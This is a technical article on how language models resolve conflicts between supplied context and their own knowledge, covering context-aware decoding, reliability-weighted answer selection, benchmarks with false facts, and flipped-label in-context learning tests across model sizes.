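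S(π) = π S(1) + (1 − π) S(0)

which is a straight line in π. The best attainable score at each π is the maximum over all such lines, and a maximum of straight lines is convex. A fixed policy can touch this curve, but wherever it isn't optimal, a policy that uses π beats it.

A policy is fixed in this sense if the same document leads to the same decision whatever the value of π, even if the policy involves careful study of every document. The proof doesn't show how much such a policy loses. If each document contained enough evidence to settle whether it was right, a fixed policy could make perfect decisions at every value of π, and knowing π would add nothing. How much knowing π helps depends on how much doubt remains after the model has used the evidence, and only an experiment can measure that.

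Operators should also expect the context to be less reliable in conflicts than it is overall. Suppose 90% of documents are right, the model is right 70% of the time from memory, and their errors are independent. The document alone is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and the model alone in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the document 79% of the time, compared with its overall accuracy of 90%. If π is the documents' accuracy and *m* is the model's accuracy from memory, the odds in favour of the document are π/(1 − π) divided by *m*/(1 − *m*), and they are even when π = *m*.

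### What disagreement reveals

A developer who doesn't know π might hope to adjust the model's deference automatically, according to how strongly the context and its memory disagree. This idea grew out of context-aware decoding (CAD), a method that Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence* for models that cling to outdated knowledge. One such model read that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and still answered that it had won two. CAD has the model score each possible next word twice, with and without the document, and combines the results:

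adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it

Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and the developers used α = 1 for conflicts. Suppose the model gives "three" a probability of 10% without the document and 40% with it, and "two" gets the rest. The document has multiplied the odds of "three" by 6, from 1:9 to 2:3. With α = 1, CAD multiplies them by 6 again, to 4:1, so the model answers "three". In Bayesian terms, this treats one document as two independent documents that agree.

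CAD raised the accuracy of LLaMA-30B from 9.6% to 37.7% on a test called NQ-Swap. But NQ-Swap replaces the right answer in each document with a random one and counts the replacement as correct, so it measures how faithfully a model follows the document. A model that correctly rejected the false answer would lose marks.

CAD can sharply reduce accuracy when the context doesn't conflict with what the model already knows. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, found that it cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA quiz questions from 85.7% to 40.2%. Their method, also called AdaCAD, sets α at each step to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the document. This divergence measures how much the two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. AdaCAD raised accuracy on TriviaQA back to 82.5%, and over six sets of questions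 it beat CAD by an average of 14.2 points and ordinary decoding by 2.4. Most of those tests supplied a context known to contain the answer, so they don't show how AdaCAD performs when the context is wrong.

AdaCAD relies more on the document the more the document contradicts the model's memory. It measures the contradiction as the divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the document, which stays the same if the two are swapped. If the correct answer is Ottawa, following the document is right when the memory favours Toronto and the document favours Ottawa, and wrong when these are reversed, but the divergence is the same in both cases.

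Pham and Tran turned this into a proof with one further assumption, that the size of the divergence is unrelated to which source is right. Let ρ_c be the share of conflicts in which the context is right, and ρ_m the share in which the model is right. A policy that follows the context with probability *g*_c, answers from memory with probability *g*_m and otherwise abstains has an expected score of

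(2ρ_c − 1) *g*_c + (2ρ_m − 1) *g*_m

If the divergence is unrelated to whether the context or the model is right, ρ_c and ρ_m are the same at every level of divergence. Because the expression is linear in the two probabilities, the best policy is always to follow the context, always to use memory or always to abstain, and varying the choice with the divergence can't improve on it. When the context is usually wrong in conflicts, and no more often right than the model, leaning further towards it as the divergence grows makes the score worse.

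Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee the further assumption. For instance, a model might be more confident when its memory is right, and a confident model diverges further from a document that contradicts its memory. High divergence would then suggest that the document was wrong. The assumption therefore needs to be tested for each model.

### Changing only the context

Pham and Tran built a benchmark, GRACE, that changes only the facts supplied with each question. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database in which each entry links two things, such as a book and its author. Each question has four versions, which supply the original facts, omit a fact needed for the answer, replace that fact with a false one, or include both the true fact and the false one. The main results cover 675 questions in all four versions. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong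 ones.

They compared thirteen methods using two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although four of the methods ran only on Llama. The plain reader is an ordinary prompt that lets the model use both the facts and its own knowledge, or reply that it has insufficient information. Astute RAG and GenRead start from the model's memory, and GenRead doesn't read the supplied facts at all. These are some of the scores with Llama:

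| Method | Original facts | False fact |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 55.7 | −19.1 |
| CAD | 60.3 | −45.5 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | −61.5 |
| Astute RAG | 21.5 | −8.9 |
| GenRead | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| Pham and Tran's system, π = 0.25 | 57.6 | −4.1 |

None of the thirteen methods did well on both kinds of context. AdaCAD scored highest with the original facts, but it did so badly with false ones that it beats the plain reader only when more than about 79% of contexts are correct.

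Some of AdaCAD's worst results came on the 267 questions that Llama could answer correctly without any context. With a false fact in the prompt, AdaCAD answered 69.7% of them incorrectly, compared with 47.9% for CAD and 19.9% for the plain reader. Each was right on only 11% to 13%, so the main difference is that the plain reader usually declined to answer.

The measurements partly support the explanation that the divergence misdirects AdaCAD. Among prompts with a false fact, α averaged 0.375 when Llama knew the answer and 0.367 when it didn't, a difference well within the margin of error. So AdaCAD pushed just as hard towards the context when doing so would corrupt a right answer. But this comparison covers only false contexts, and the proof also requires the divergence to be similar when the context is right and the model is wrong.

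Other details suggest that α alone doesn't explain AdaCAD's errors. CAD fixes α at 1, far above AdaCAD's typical value, yet it was wrong less often. The plain reader's prompt also explicitly offered "insufficient" as a reply, while CAD and AdaCAD used a different prompt, which may explain some of the gap between 19.9% and 69.7%. With Qwen, even the plain reader repeated the false fact or gave another wrong answer on 72.4% of the questions whose answers the model knew. The results are a good reason not to use AdaCAD where contexts are often wrong, but they don't isolate the cause of its errors.

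### Putting π back into the decision

Pham and Tran's system gathers evidence about the model's knowledge before choosing an answer. The model reads the question and the facts, then writes short notes from its prior knowledge, including any fact it labels as false. It does this six times, and a small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many runs produced it. The model then reports the information in the context separately from its prior knowledge. A trained classifier called the selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right.

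The selector learned from data in which a quarter of the contexts were right, so its probabilities assume π₀ = 0.25. For a deployment with a different π, the system adjusts the probability P of any answer that comes from the context:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

The logit of a probability is its log-odds. The formula follows from Bayes' theorem, because the evidence for the answer stays the same and only the prior odds change. If the selector gives the context's answer a 40% chance at π₀ = 0.25, that chance rises to 86% at π = 0.75 and falls to 18% at π = 0.1.

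This is exact only if the selector is well calibrated and only π differs between the training data and the new deployment. The system also leaves the probability of the model's own answer unchanged. In a conflict the two answers can't both be right, so that probability should fall as the context answer's probability rises. Instead, the context answer could rise to 86% while the model's answer stayed at, say, 45%. The system therefore favours memory slightly more than Bayes' theorem would.

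To test the system, the researchers mixed the original and false versions of the questions in different proportions and set π to the true share of right contexts. At each proportion they compared it with whichever existing method had turned out best there:

| Share of right contexts | Lead with Qwen, in points | Lead with Llama, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.7 | 10.7 |
| 25% | 25.8 | 11.7 |
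| 50% | 21.3 | 4.4 |
| 75% | 11.4 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The Llama result at 75% and both results at 99% are within the margin of error. When nearly every context is right, a system can gain little over always following it. Choosing the best rival after seeing the scores favored the rivals, but the system had the larger advantages of knowing the true π and having trained on questions of the same kind.

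Knowing π exactly mattered less than having the notes. On the full benchmark, with its four kinds of context, varying π between 0.1 and 0.5 changed the overall score by less than 2 points, while removing the notes lowered the score by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama. But a badly wrong π was still harmful. With π at 0.99, Qwen's score on false facts dropped from 17.9 to −63.7, about the same as the plain reader's.

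Stating both answers also helps in a much simpler method. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, had Gemini-2.5-Flash write down the answer implied by the retrieved text and its own answer, identify the claim on which they differed, and then decide. On 2,250 questions with misleading text, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.1%. Just telling the model to override text that conflicted with established facts raised accuracy to 73.5%, so that instruction may account for about two thirds of the gain. Every text in this comparison was misleading, so any method that favours the model's own knowledge would tend to score well. The same instruction could lower accuracy where the text is right and the model is out of date.

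### Where the advantage shrank or disappeared

After registering their hypotheses, Pham and Tran also tested the system on material it hadn't been trained on. On ClashEval, a set of questions paired with passages, 89% of which contain an altered answer, the system scored −29.1 with Llama, against −40.2 for the plain reader and −50.4 for AdaCAD. GenRead did much better, at −9.5, by ignoring the passages and often declining to answer. With Qwen, the system scored −22.5 and tied with Astute RAG.

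These scores are all bad in absolute terms. A model that refused every question would have scored 0, and one that applied the 50% threshold to accurate probabilities would average at least 0. The scores were bad because the selector's probabilities were inaccurate. With Llama, it gave its answers an average 49% chance of being right, but only 18% were. Setting π to the true share of unaltered passages barely helped, because it corrected the prior but not the selector's errors in interpreting an unfamiliar kind of text.

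This weakness is worse when the stakes are high. With Qwen, if no more than 5% of the answers given could be wrong, the system could answer 93% of the questions when every passage was genuine, but only 16% when a tenth of the passages were altered. The researchers don't consider the system reliable enough for medical or legal decisions.

The system didn't help where the model lacked knowledge. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong about 60% of the time when it answered from memory. The system scored 2.0 at π = 0.25, while the plain reader scored 11.4. Raising π to 0.99 increased the system's score to only 8.8. We can learn little from this test with Llama, because it never began an answer with yes or no when given the plain reader's prompt.

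A model's memory can also be confidently wrong. In one case, all six sets of notes gave the same wrong doctoral adviser for Richard Dawkins. Six runs of one model share the same mistaken memory, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent sources. Memory can also be out of date. Jeripity Venkata distinguishes how often a fact appeared in training from whether it has a single stable version. The name of the current prime minister, for example, may be very familiar to a model and still be outdated. With Qwen, Pham and Tran's system scored 16.1 points lower than the plain reader on questions about organisations, including who owns or runs them, when the supplied facts were right.

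Whoever applies the rule must also supply π. The researchers suggest 0.25 for unverified contexts, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for curated ones, and leave estimating it from unlabelled traffic to future work. These values are starting points, and a team that can check a sample of its own conflicts will get a better estimate.

### From documents to demonstrations

All of these experiments used documents or database facts, not worked examples. The reasoning applies to worked examples only under further assumptions, including one about what counts as a right answer. For worked examples, π has to be the share of cases in which the user wants the answer the examples imply. This share will differ between examples that define a convention and examples that assert facts, so a single value for a whole application could be wrong for both.

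The examples must also imply a definite answer. A document can state that the capital is Toronto, but eight labelled reviews only suggest a rule, which the model has to infer. If more than one rule fits, as with one-sided labels, the model has to divide its probability among the rules before weighing any of them against its prior knowledge.

The rule assumes that right sets of examples look much the same from one deployment to the next, that wrong sets do too, and that only the proportion of each changes. Attackers are likely to break this assumption. Once they know which patterns the model treats as reliable, they can produce more of them, and a selector trained on careless mistakes will be overconfident about deliberate ones. The trouble with ClashEval's passages suggests that even an innocent change of format can break the assumption.

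The crossing point at π = *m* doesn't apply to flipped labels in a task with two answers, because it assumes the model's accuracy from memory is the same whether the context is right or wrong. With the film prompt, a model that reads reviews well is right from memory exactly when the examples are wrong. Following the examples then scores 2π − 1 and relying on memory scores 1 − 2π, so they cross at π = ½, however good the model is at judging reviews. Both scores are still straight lines, and the general proof still applies.

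Finally, one set of examples often affects many answers. If a user labels ten thousand reviews with a single prompt and the examples are wrong, nearly all the labels will be wrong. The average score over many users is the same as if the errors were independent, but each user gets nearly all the labels right or nearly all wrong. A team estimating π should therefore count how many separate sets of examples proved right, treating all the labels from one prompt as a single observation.

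## Testing whether a model follows reversed labels

A deference policy that has a model follow examples contradicting its training works only if the model can follow them. Researchers usually measure this ability with the flipped-label test, which repeats the film prompt with many reviews. They reverse the labels on the examples, ask the model to label new reviews, and count how often it gives the reversed answer.

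### Running and scoring the test

The tester first needs a task that the model normally does well, because a model that can't tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones can't reverse the distinction either. The examples should include both labels equally often, since one-sided labels can teach a model to give the same answer every time. The tester then runs each prompt once with correct labels and once with every label reversed. Some experiments also reverse only a quarter, half or three quarters of the labels. With two labels, reversing half of them at random leaves no pattern to follow. Drawing new examples for each test item helps prevent one unusual set from deciding the result.

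There are two ways to score the answers. Wei and colleagues kept the original labels in the answer key, so a model that follows the reversal scores below 50%, and one that follows it perfectly scores 0%. Others also reverse the answer key, so a model that follows the reversal scores above 50%. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), which studies further training on arbitrary labels, scores its flipped-label test this way.

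To convert between the two, let A be the share of answers that match the original labels, F the share that match the flipped ones (the following rate), and U the share that match neither. With two labels,

A + F + U = 100%

If every answer is one of the two labels, an accuracy of 22.5% against the original key means a following rate of 77.5%. If 5% of the answers are neither label, the same accuracy means a following rate of 72.5%. Wei and colleagues mention, for example, that small models sometimes answered a question when they were supposed to say whether it duplicated another one. Krishna Kumar drops answers that are neither label before scoring, so accuracy and following rate always add up to 100% on two-label tasks.

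Subtracting accuracy from 100% doesn't give the rate at which a model follows reversed labels when there are more than two labels. Krishna Kumar's news task had four topics, and the reversed examples moved each label one place along, so that world news became "sports", sports became "business", and so on. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy was 85.6% after eight correct examples and 43.9% after eight shifted ones. Subtracting 43.9 from 100 would give a following rate of 56.1%, but only 20.8% of the answers matched the shifted labels. The other 35.3% matched neither the correct label nor the shifted one, so the examples confused the model more often than they taught it the new rule.

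Even a perfect follower will misread some reviews. Suppose a model applies the reversed rule to a share *f* of the reviews and the ordinary rule to the rest, and reads reviews correctly with probability *a* in both cases. Its accuracy against the original labels is then

A = (1 − *f*)*a* + *f*(1 − *a*) = *a* − *f*(2*a* − 1)

so *f* = (*a* − A)/(2*a* − 1). The tester can estimate *a* from the prompts with correct labels. If *a* is 90.3% and A is 22.5%, then *f* is about 84%, somewhat higher than the following rate of 77.5%. When *a* is close to 50%, the denominator is close to zero and the test can't measure anything.

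The prompts with correct labels also help identify models that only appear to follow flipped labels. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 34.8% after eight flipped examples, so it seemed to follow the flipped labels 65.2% of the time. But it scored only 42.9% after eight correct examples. With one example, it scored about 33.5% whether the label was right or wrong. About two thirds of the sentence pairs in this collection mean the same thing, so the model was probably answering "different" nearly every time.

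### The early evidence that size matters

Wei and colleagues ran the test in 2023 on five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. The flipped-label experiments used two-label tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech and recognising duplicate questions. Each prompt had 16 examples per class, and each dataset supplied 100 test items.

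With correct labels, larger models did better than smaller ones. As the share of flipped labels rose, the small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat, while the large models' accuracy fell well below 50%. The drop was clearest in text-davinci-002, the most capable InstructGPT model in the study, whose accuracy fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, which means it followed the flipped labels about 69% of the time. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did not fall clearly below chance at any size.

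The sample was large enough to support the main result. With 100 test items, a model guessing at random will usually score between 40% and 60% on one dataset, and its average over six datasets should fall within about 4 points of 50%. The 22.5% is far outside that range, although a modest dip on a single dataset could be due to chance.

The evidence about what separates large models from small ones is weaker. Wei and colleagues classed every GPT-3 model as "small", even the largest, which has about 175 billion parameters, because none fell far below chance when the labels were reversed. Part of the reason may be that GPT-3 couldn't do some of the tasks. On detecting duplicate questions and on textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), it was at chance even with correct labels, so it had no correct judgements to reverse. The largest InstructGPT and Codex models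 scored above 80% on the same two tasks with correct labels.

The effect of flipping labels also depends on the task. On a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, it lowered accuracy in every model family, including in the small models. Wei and colleagues couldn't explain why. One possibility is that models have a weaker prior about "subjective" and "objective" than about "positive" and "negative", so a few examples are enough to change what the words mean to the model.

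Arbitrary labels help to show whether a model fails on flipped labels because its prior is strong or because it is generally unable to learn from examples. When answers were scored against the labeling used in the examples, models nearly always did better with "foo" and "bar" than with flipped labels. The largest gap was 74 points, for text-curie-001, a medium-sized InstructGPT model, on film reviews. This model could evidently learn a pairing from examples, but not when the pairing contradicted the usual meanings of the words.

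Flan-PaLM shows the same split. Its 8-billion-parameter version was 9.6 points better than PaLM's at learning arbitrary labels, but the Flan-PaLM models were worse at following flipped ones. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened both the models' ability to learn from examples and their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings. Instruction-tuned models can still follow reversed labels, though. Text-davinci-002, one of the InstructGPT models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, followed flipped labels more than PaLM did. OpenAI hadn't published enough about the training for Wei and colleagues to isolate the effect of instruction tuning in its models.

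### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy counts only the label a model ranks first. Suppose three models see flipped examples and then a favourable review. All of them answer "negative", but with different degrees of confidence:

| Probability of "negative" | Answer | Log-likelihood of "negative" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | "negative" | −0.60 | 0.69 |
| 80% | "negative" | −0.22 | 0.50 |
| 99% | "negative" | −0.01 | 0.06 |

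The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label in the flipped answer key, averaged over the test items. It is 0 for a model that is certain and right, and about −0.69 for one that gives each of two labels 50%. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, whichever label is right. It is 0 for a model that is certain and about 0.69 for one that is evenly split between two labels. Testers need both numbers because a model can be confidently wrong, with low entropy and a very low log-likelihood.

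Kossen and colleagues applied these measures to nine tasks, using LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, most with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They also measured performance after each example in the prompt, up to the model's context limit. This took no extra computation, because a model processing a prompt already predicts each label from the text before it.

The first experiment used random labels, where earlier studies had seen only small drops in performance. For LLaMA-2-70B on film reviews, random labels lowered the average log-likelihood by 0.51, which is equivalent to dividing the probability of the right label by about 1.7, for example from 90% to 54%. A model could lose that much confidence and still rank the right label first, so its accuracy need not change.

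With flipped labels, the models came to predict the reversed answers more often than chance, including models smaller than those Wei and colleagues had said could do this. But they remained less sure of the flipped labels than of the ordinary ones. Their entropy levelled off as examples were added, and it was still higher than with correct labels when the prompt was full. On film reviews, the difference was 0.52 for LLaMA-2-7B, 0.48 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 0.17 for the 70-billion one.

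Larger models didn't always have smaller gaps. On hate speech, the gaps for the same three models were 0.10, 0.19 and 0.26. A small gap can also mean that the model was unsure even with correct labels, so it doesn't prove that the model adapted well.

Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples can't fully overcome preferences from pretraining. They dispute the earlier claims that large models override their priors and that small ones don't change their predictions. Their results agree with those of Wei and colleagues more than this suggests. Wei and colleagues checked which label the model ranked first, and by that standard the large models did override their priors. Kossen and colleagues checked whether a model becomes as confident with reversed labels as with ordinary ones, a much harder standard.

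It's also debatable whether a model should be as confident with reversed labels as with ordinary ones. Even after many reversed examples, it can't tell whether the user redefined the labels or mixed up two columns, so the lasting gap in confidence might reflect sensible doubt. If so, telling the model that the labels are reversed should remove most of the gap. Kossen and colleagues tried such instructions and found that they helped at first but stopped helping as examples accumulated. That favours their explanation over sensible doubt, at least for the models they tested. None of those models had been trained on human feedback, though, and models with that training generally make better use of instructions.

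The same study tested whether models can learn a relationship that couldn't have been in their training data. Two of the researchers gave the models private messages they had written to each other and asked who wrote each one. All but one model did better than chance. Like the results with "foo" and "bar", this suggests that models often have trouble with flipped labels because of what they already know about the words.

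### A theory of the effect of size

Shi and colleagues derive the effect of size from two simplified models. In the first, each input is a list of numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of them. The weights change from task to task, so the model has to work them out from the examples. After training, its prediction for a new input *x* has the form

prediction = (1/M) × [*y*₁ *s*(*x*₁, *x*) + … + *y*_M *s*(*x*_M, *x*)]

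where M is the number of examples, *y* their labels, and *s* a score for how similar an example is to the new input. Shi and colleagues represent a model's size by the number of features, *r*, that it can use to judge similarity. A small model keeps the features that vary most and ignores the rest.

Covering more features helps if they matter to the task. If the first *r* already contain everything useful, going from *r* to *r*′ features increases the expected error by approximately

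[(*r*′ − *r*)/M] × (signal strength + label noise)

With 16 examples, each unnecessary feature adds a sixteenth of the sum in the second bracket. The larger model does worse even when the labels contain no noise, because irrelevant features of the examples line up with the labels by chance. Noisy labels make the difference larger, though adding more examples reduces it.

The second model handles a task in which the label depends on whether two hidden yes-or-no features agree. Here, size means the number of attention heads. Suppose a small model covers 4 important features and a large one covers 1,024 features. By the paper's formula, the small model takes in only 3/11 as much irrelevant variation as the large one.

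Shi and colleagues supported the theory with experiments on Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 16 examples and 1,000 test prompts per dataset. As the share of flipped labels rose, the larger models lost more accuracy. When they added an irrelevant sentence to each review in another test, the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both the review and the addition, while the 13-billion-parameter model attended mostly to the review.

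But the theory describes random label errors, and the paper's formulas give a different result when every label is reversed. In the first model, changing the sign of every label changes the sign of the prediction, so the model follows the reversal completely at any size. In the second, the attention heads come in pairs with opposite weights, so each pair contributes a multiple of |*z*|, where *z* is proportional to the example labels. Reversing the labels turns *z* into −*z* but leaves |*z*| the same, so this model ignores the reversal completely, also at any size.

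The difference comes from the training tasks. In the first model's training, every set of weights was as common as its exact opposite, so reversed tasks were not unusual. In the second model's training, one label always meant "the features agree" and never the opposite. The theory therefore gives a plausible reason why scattered labelling errors disturb large models more, but it doesn't explain why text-davinci-002 followed consistently reversed labels. The formulas suggest looking at how often redefined labels appeared in a model's training, which need not depend on the model's size.

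There is other evidence that size alone doesn't determine whether a model can override what it already knows. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues tested models in a game whose physical laws are written as rules that can change, such as a rule that lava is safe. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones at suppressing their prior knowledge. The models were given stated rules rather than examples, but the conflict with prior knowledge is similar.

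### Small models and a misleading zero

By 2025, small open models could do much of what Wei and colleagues had seen only in large ones. Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors* reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but this isn't evidence to the contrary. The formula for the rate includes a condition that no answer can meet, so the rate is zero for any model. The paper's introduction describes the rate differently, in words that fit how often a model follows the reversed labels.

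The ordinary accuracy figures are more informative. These are the results for all eight models on film reviews with eight examples, with the following rate worked out by subtraction:

| Model | Accuracy, correct examples | Accuracy, flipped examples | Following rate, flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, not instruction-tuned | 91.9% | 37.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
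| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 90.7% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8% | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1% | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 84.2% | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

The first row contradicts Krishna Kumar's conclusion that small models cannot flip their labels. Llama-3.1-8B followed the flipped labels on 62.6% of the reviews, and from the formula for *f* we can estimate that it applied the reversed rule to about 65% of them. It used a quarter as many examples as Wei and colleagues, and has less than a twentieth of the parameters of the GPT-3 model whose accuracy never fell clearly below chance. The comparison is rough because the studies averaged over different tasks. Still, a parameter-count threshold from 2023 is a poor guide to newer models, which are trained on far more text.

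The Gemma models don't follow a simple trend with size either. The 4-billion-parameter model followed the labels less than both the smaller and larger models. Instruction tuning has a more consistent effect. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B followed flipped labels more than its instruction-tuned version on four of the five two-label datasets, in line with the PaLM results.

Krishna Kumar's prompts told the model to classify sentiment, which may have made the ordinary meaning of the labels harder to override. Wei and colleagues' standard prompts only marked the "Input" and "Output". In their related test with arbitrary labels, the smallest Codex model did worse when the prompt used words such as "Review" and "Sentiment", while the largest was almost unaffected.

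### Reading a score near 50%

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's following rate was 52.6% on one set of film reviews and 51.6% on another. Both are close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so they don't show that the model learned the reversed rule. The examples may still have had an effect, because without them the model disagreed with the ordinary label on only 9.6% of the first set, and its following rate there would have stayed at about that level if it had ignored the reversal.

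Several kinds of behaviour would produce a score near 50%. The model might be unsure about every review. It might reverse its answers completely after some sets of examples and not at all after others. Or it might give the same label to every review, which is right half the time on a balanced test. Krishna Kumar's averages don't distinguish between these possibilities.

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) shows that the last of these is a real risk. Guo and Yuan gave correctly labelled examples to five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Three were diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out words over several passes, and two write text from left to right. With eight examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered "positive" for 91% of 200 test sentences, and its accuracy was near 50%. When the labels were "circle" and "square", all five models answered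 "circle" every time.

The way to detect this is to measure the log-odds of the two labels for each test item:

log-odds = log [P("positive") / P("negative")]

A tester can average the log-odds separately over favourable and unfavourable reviews. The average is higher for favourable reviews if the model uses the labels' ordinary meanings, and lower if it has adopted the reversal. If the averages are the same, the model isn't using the content of the review. Guo and Yuan found 45 cases in which a model gave nearly all its answers to one label. Subtracting the average log-odds from every item restored the balance between the labels in all 45 cases and the accuracy in 36. In those 36, the model could tell the sentences apart, but a constant preference for one label had hidden this.

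The collapse depends heavily on the prompt. Krishna Kumar's similar Llama model scored 92.5% with eight correct examples and a prompt that described the task and used the abbreviations "POS" and "NEG". Before flipping the labels, testers should therefore check that the model uses both labels when the examples are correct.

### Other architectures and other tasks

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to look back at any earlier part of the prompt. State-space models, such as Mamba, instead compress the text so far into a fixed-size summary, which might make it harder for them to pick up a reversed rule. Wang, Tse and Zhu compared two state-space models, three transformers and two hybrids, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 16 datasets that require understanding a passage.

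All seven models scored higher against the reversed answer key with examples than without, and the transformers improved most as the number of examples rose to 32. Mamba2 and the hybrid Zamba2 had gained almost nothing from correctly labeled examples, so Wang, Tse and Zhu took the two models' improvement on reversed labels as evidence that both can learn new associations from a prompt.

The gains are hard to interpret because the starting point is so low. A model that gets 70% of two-label items right without examples scores 30% when the answer key is reversed. If the flipped examples only make it guess at random, its score rises to 50%, a gain of 20 points even though it hasn't learned the reversed rule. With correct examples, the same model would start at 70% and have much less room to improve. The result does show that flipped examples affect all three architectures. But a model's score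 against the flipped labels must be above both chance and its own starting point to show that it has learned the rule.

A reversal can also be harder to follow when the task takes some work. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle in which the model reads a series of steps and says whether they lead back to the start. In the flipped version, it had to answer "No" when they did and "Yes" when they didn't. Examples in the prompt were not enough for good performance, and models with additional training did much better. The model has to work out where the steps lead and then reverse the answer, so a wrong answer could mean that it made a mistake in following the steps.

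### The gap in the evidence on current models

None of the flipped-label results above comes from a 2026 frontier model or from a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. There seem to be no published results for such models comparable to those of Wei and colleagues. The rates at which text-davinci-002 or an 8-billion-parameter Llama followed flipped labels may therefore not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

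The closest evidence concerns other kinds of conflict. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' study of altered animal pictures, the larger models kept improving as examples increased from 16 to 32. This suggests that recent models can use examples to set aside a prior. But those examples pointed to the truth about the picture, whereas following flipped labels means adopting a different convention. The experiments with false sentences in documents show that recent models' answers depend heavily on the prompt's instructions about which source to trust. The same may well be true of flipped labels. If so, a single figure for how often each model follows them would be of little use.

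*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) has a design that would help here. It concerns models that label data according to a codebook, which defines each category, and it reverses the definitions and the examples separately:

| | Examples use the original labels | Examples use the reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original definitions | No conflict | Only the examples are reversed |
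| Reversed definitions | Only the definitions are reversed | Both are reversed |

Comparing the two cells in the bottom row shows what reversed examples add once the user has stated the new meaning. Comparing the two cells on the right shows how much the stated meaning matters when the examples stay the same. A model that follows reversed examples only when the definitions agree with them may be treating an unexplained reversal as a mistake, rather than being unable to flip its labels.

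Reasoning models also need a different way of measuring confidence. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the probability of the final label is usually close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has already settled the answer. Many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities. The tester can instead run each prompt many times, reasoning included, and count how often each label comes up. The test should also let the model add a comment, because a model restricted to one word can't point out that the labels look reversed.

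## How many examples it takes, and how order and consistency matter

Most flipped-label tests use a fixed number of examples, often eight or sixteen, and a different number can give a different result. In Krishna Kumar's test, putting one film review with a flipped label in the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy against the ordinary labels by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40. Anyone who sets a deference policy needs to know roughly how many examples it takes for a model to follow the flipped labels, and whether reordering the same examples would change that number.

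### A formula for the changeover

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula for how behaviour changes as examples accumulate. It covers two possibilities, that the pattern in the examples applies to the new item or that it doesn't. In the film prompt, the pattern would be "the labels are reversed". After N examples that all fit the pattern, its log-odds are

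log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

- b is the log-odds before the model has seen any examples. It is negative when training favours the ordinary answer.
- γ (gamma) sets how much evidence the examples carry.
- α (alpha) is the discount, between 0 and 1. When it is 0, every example adds the same amount, as in Bayes' rule with independent examples. When it is higher, each new example adds less than the one before.
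- am is the effect of steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activations to push it towards some behaviour. The strength of the push is m, and a is the change in log-odds per unit of strength.

The crossover, N*, is the number of examples at which the two possibilities are equally likely, so the log-odds are zero. Without steering, b + γN*^(1−α) = 0, which gives

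N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With steering, b + am takes the place of b.

Suppose b = −4, which means odds of about 55 to 1 against the pattern, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The log-odds are then −4 + √N, and the crossover is at 16 examples. With b = −8, it is at 64:

| Examples | Probability of the pattern, b = −4 | Probability of the pattern, b = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 50% | 2% |
| 36 | 88% | 12% |
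| 64 | 98% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 88% |

Doubling b quadruples the number of examples needed. Without the discount, the number would only double, from 4 to 8. Steering can have as large an effect as dozens of examples. With b = −4, steering by 2 units of log-odds towards the pattern lowers the crossover from 16 examples to 4, and steering by the same amount in the other direction raises it to 36.

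The discount comes from earlier measurements of how well models predict each successive example in a long prompt. The improvement follows a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example contributes A/n^α, where A is a constant. Adding up N of these contributions gives approximately

A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A/(1 − α)] × N^(1−α)

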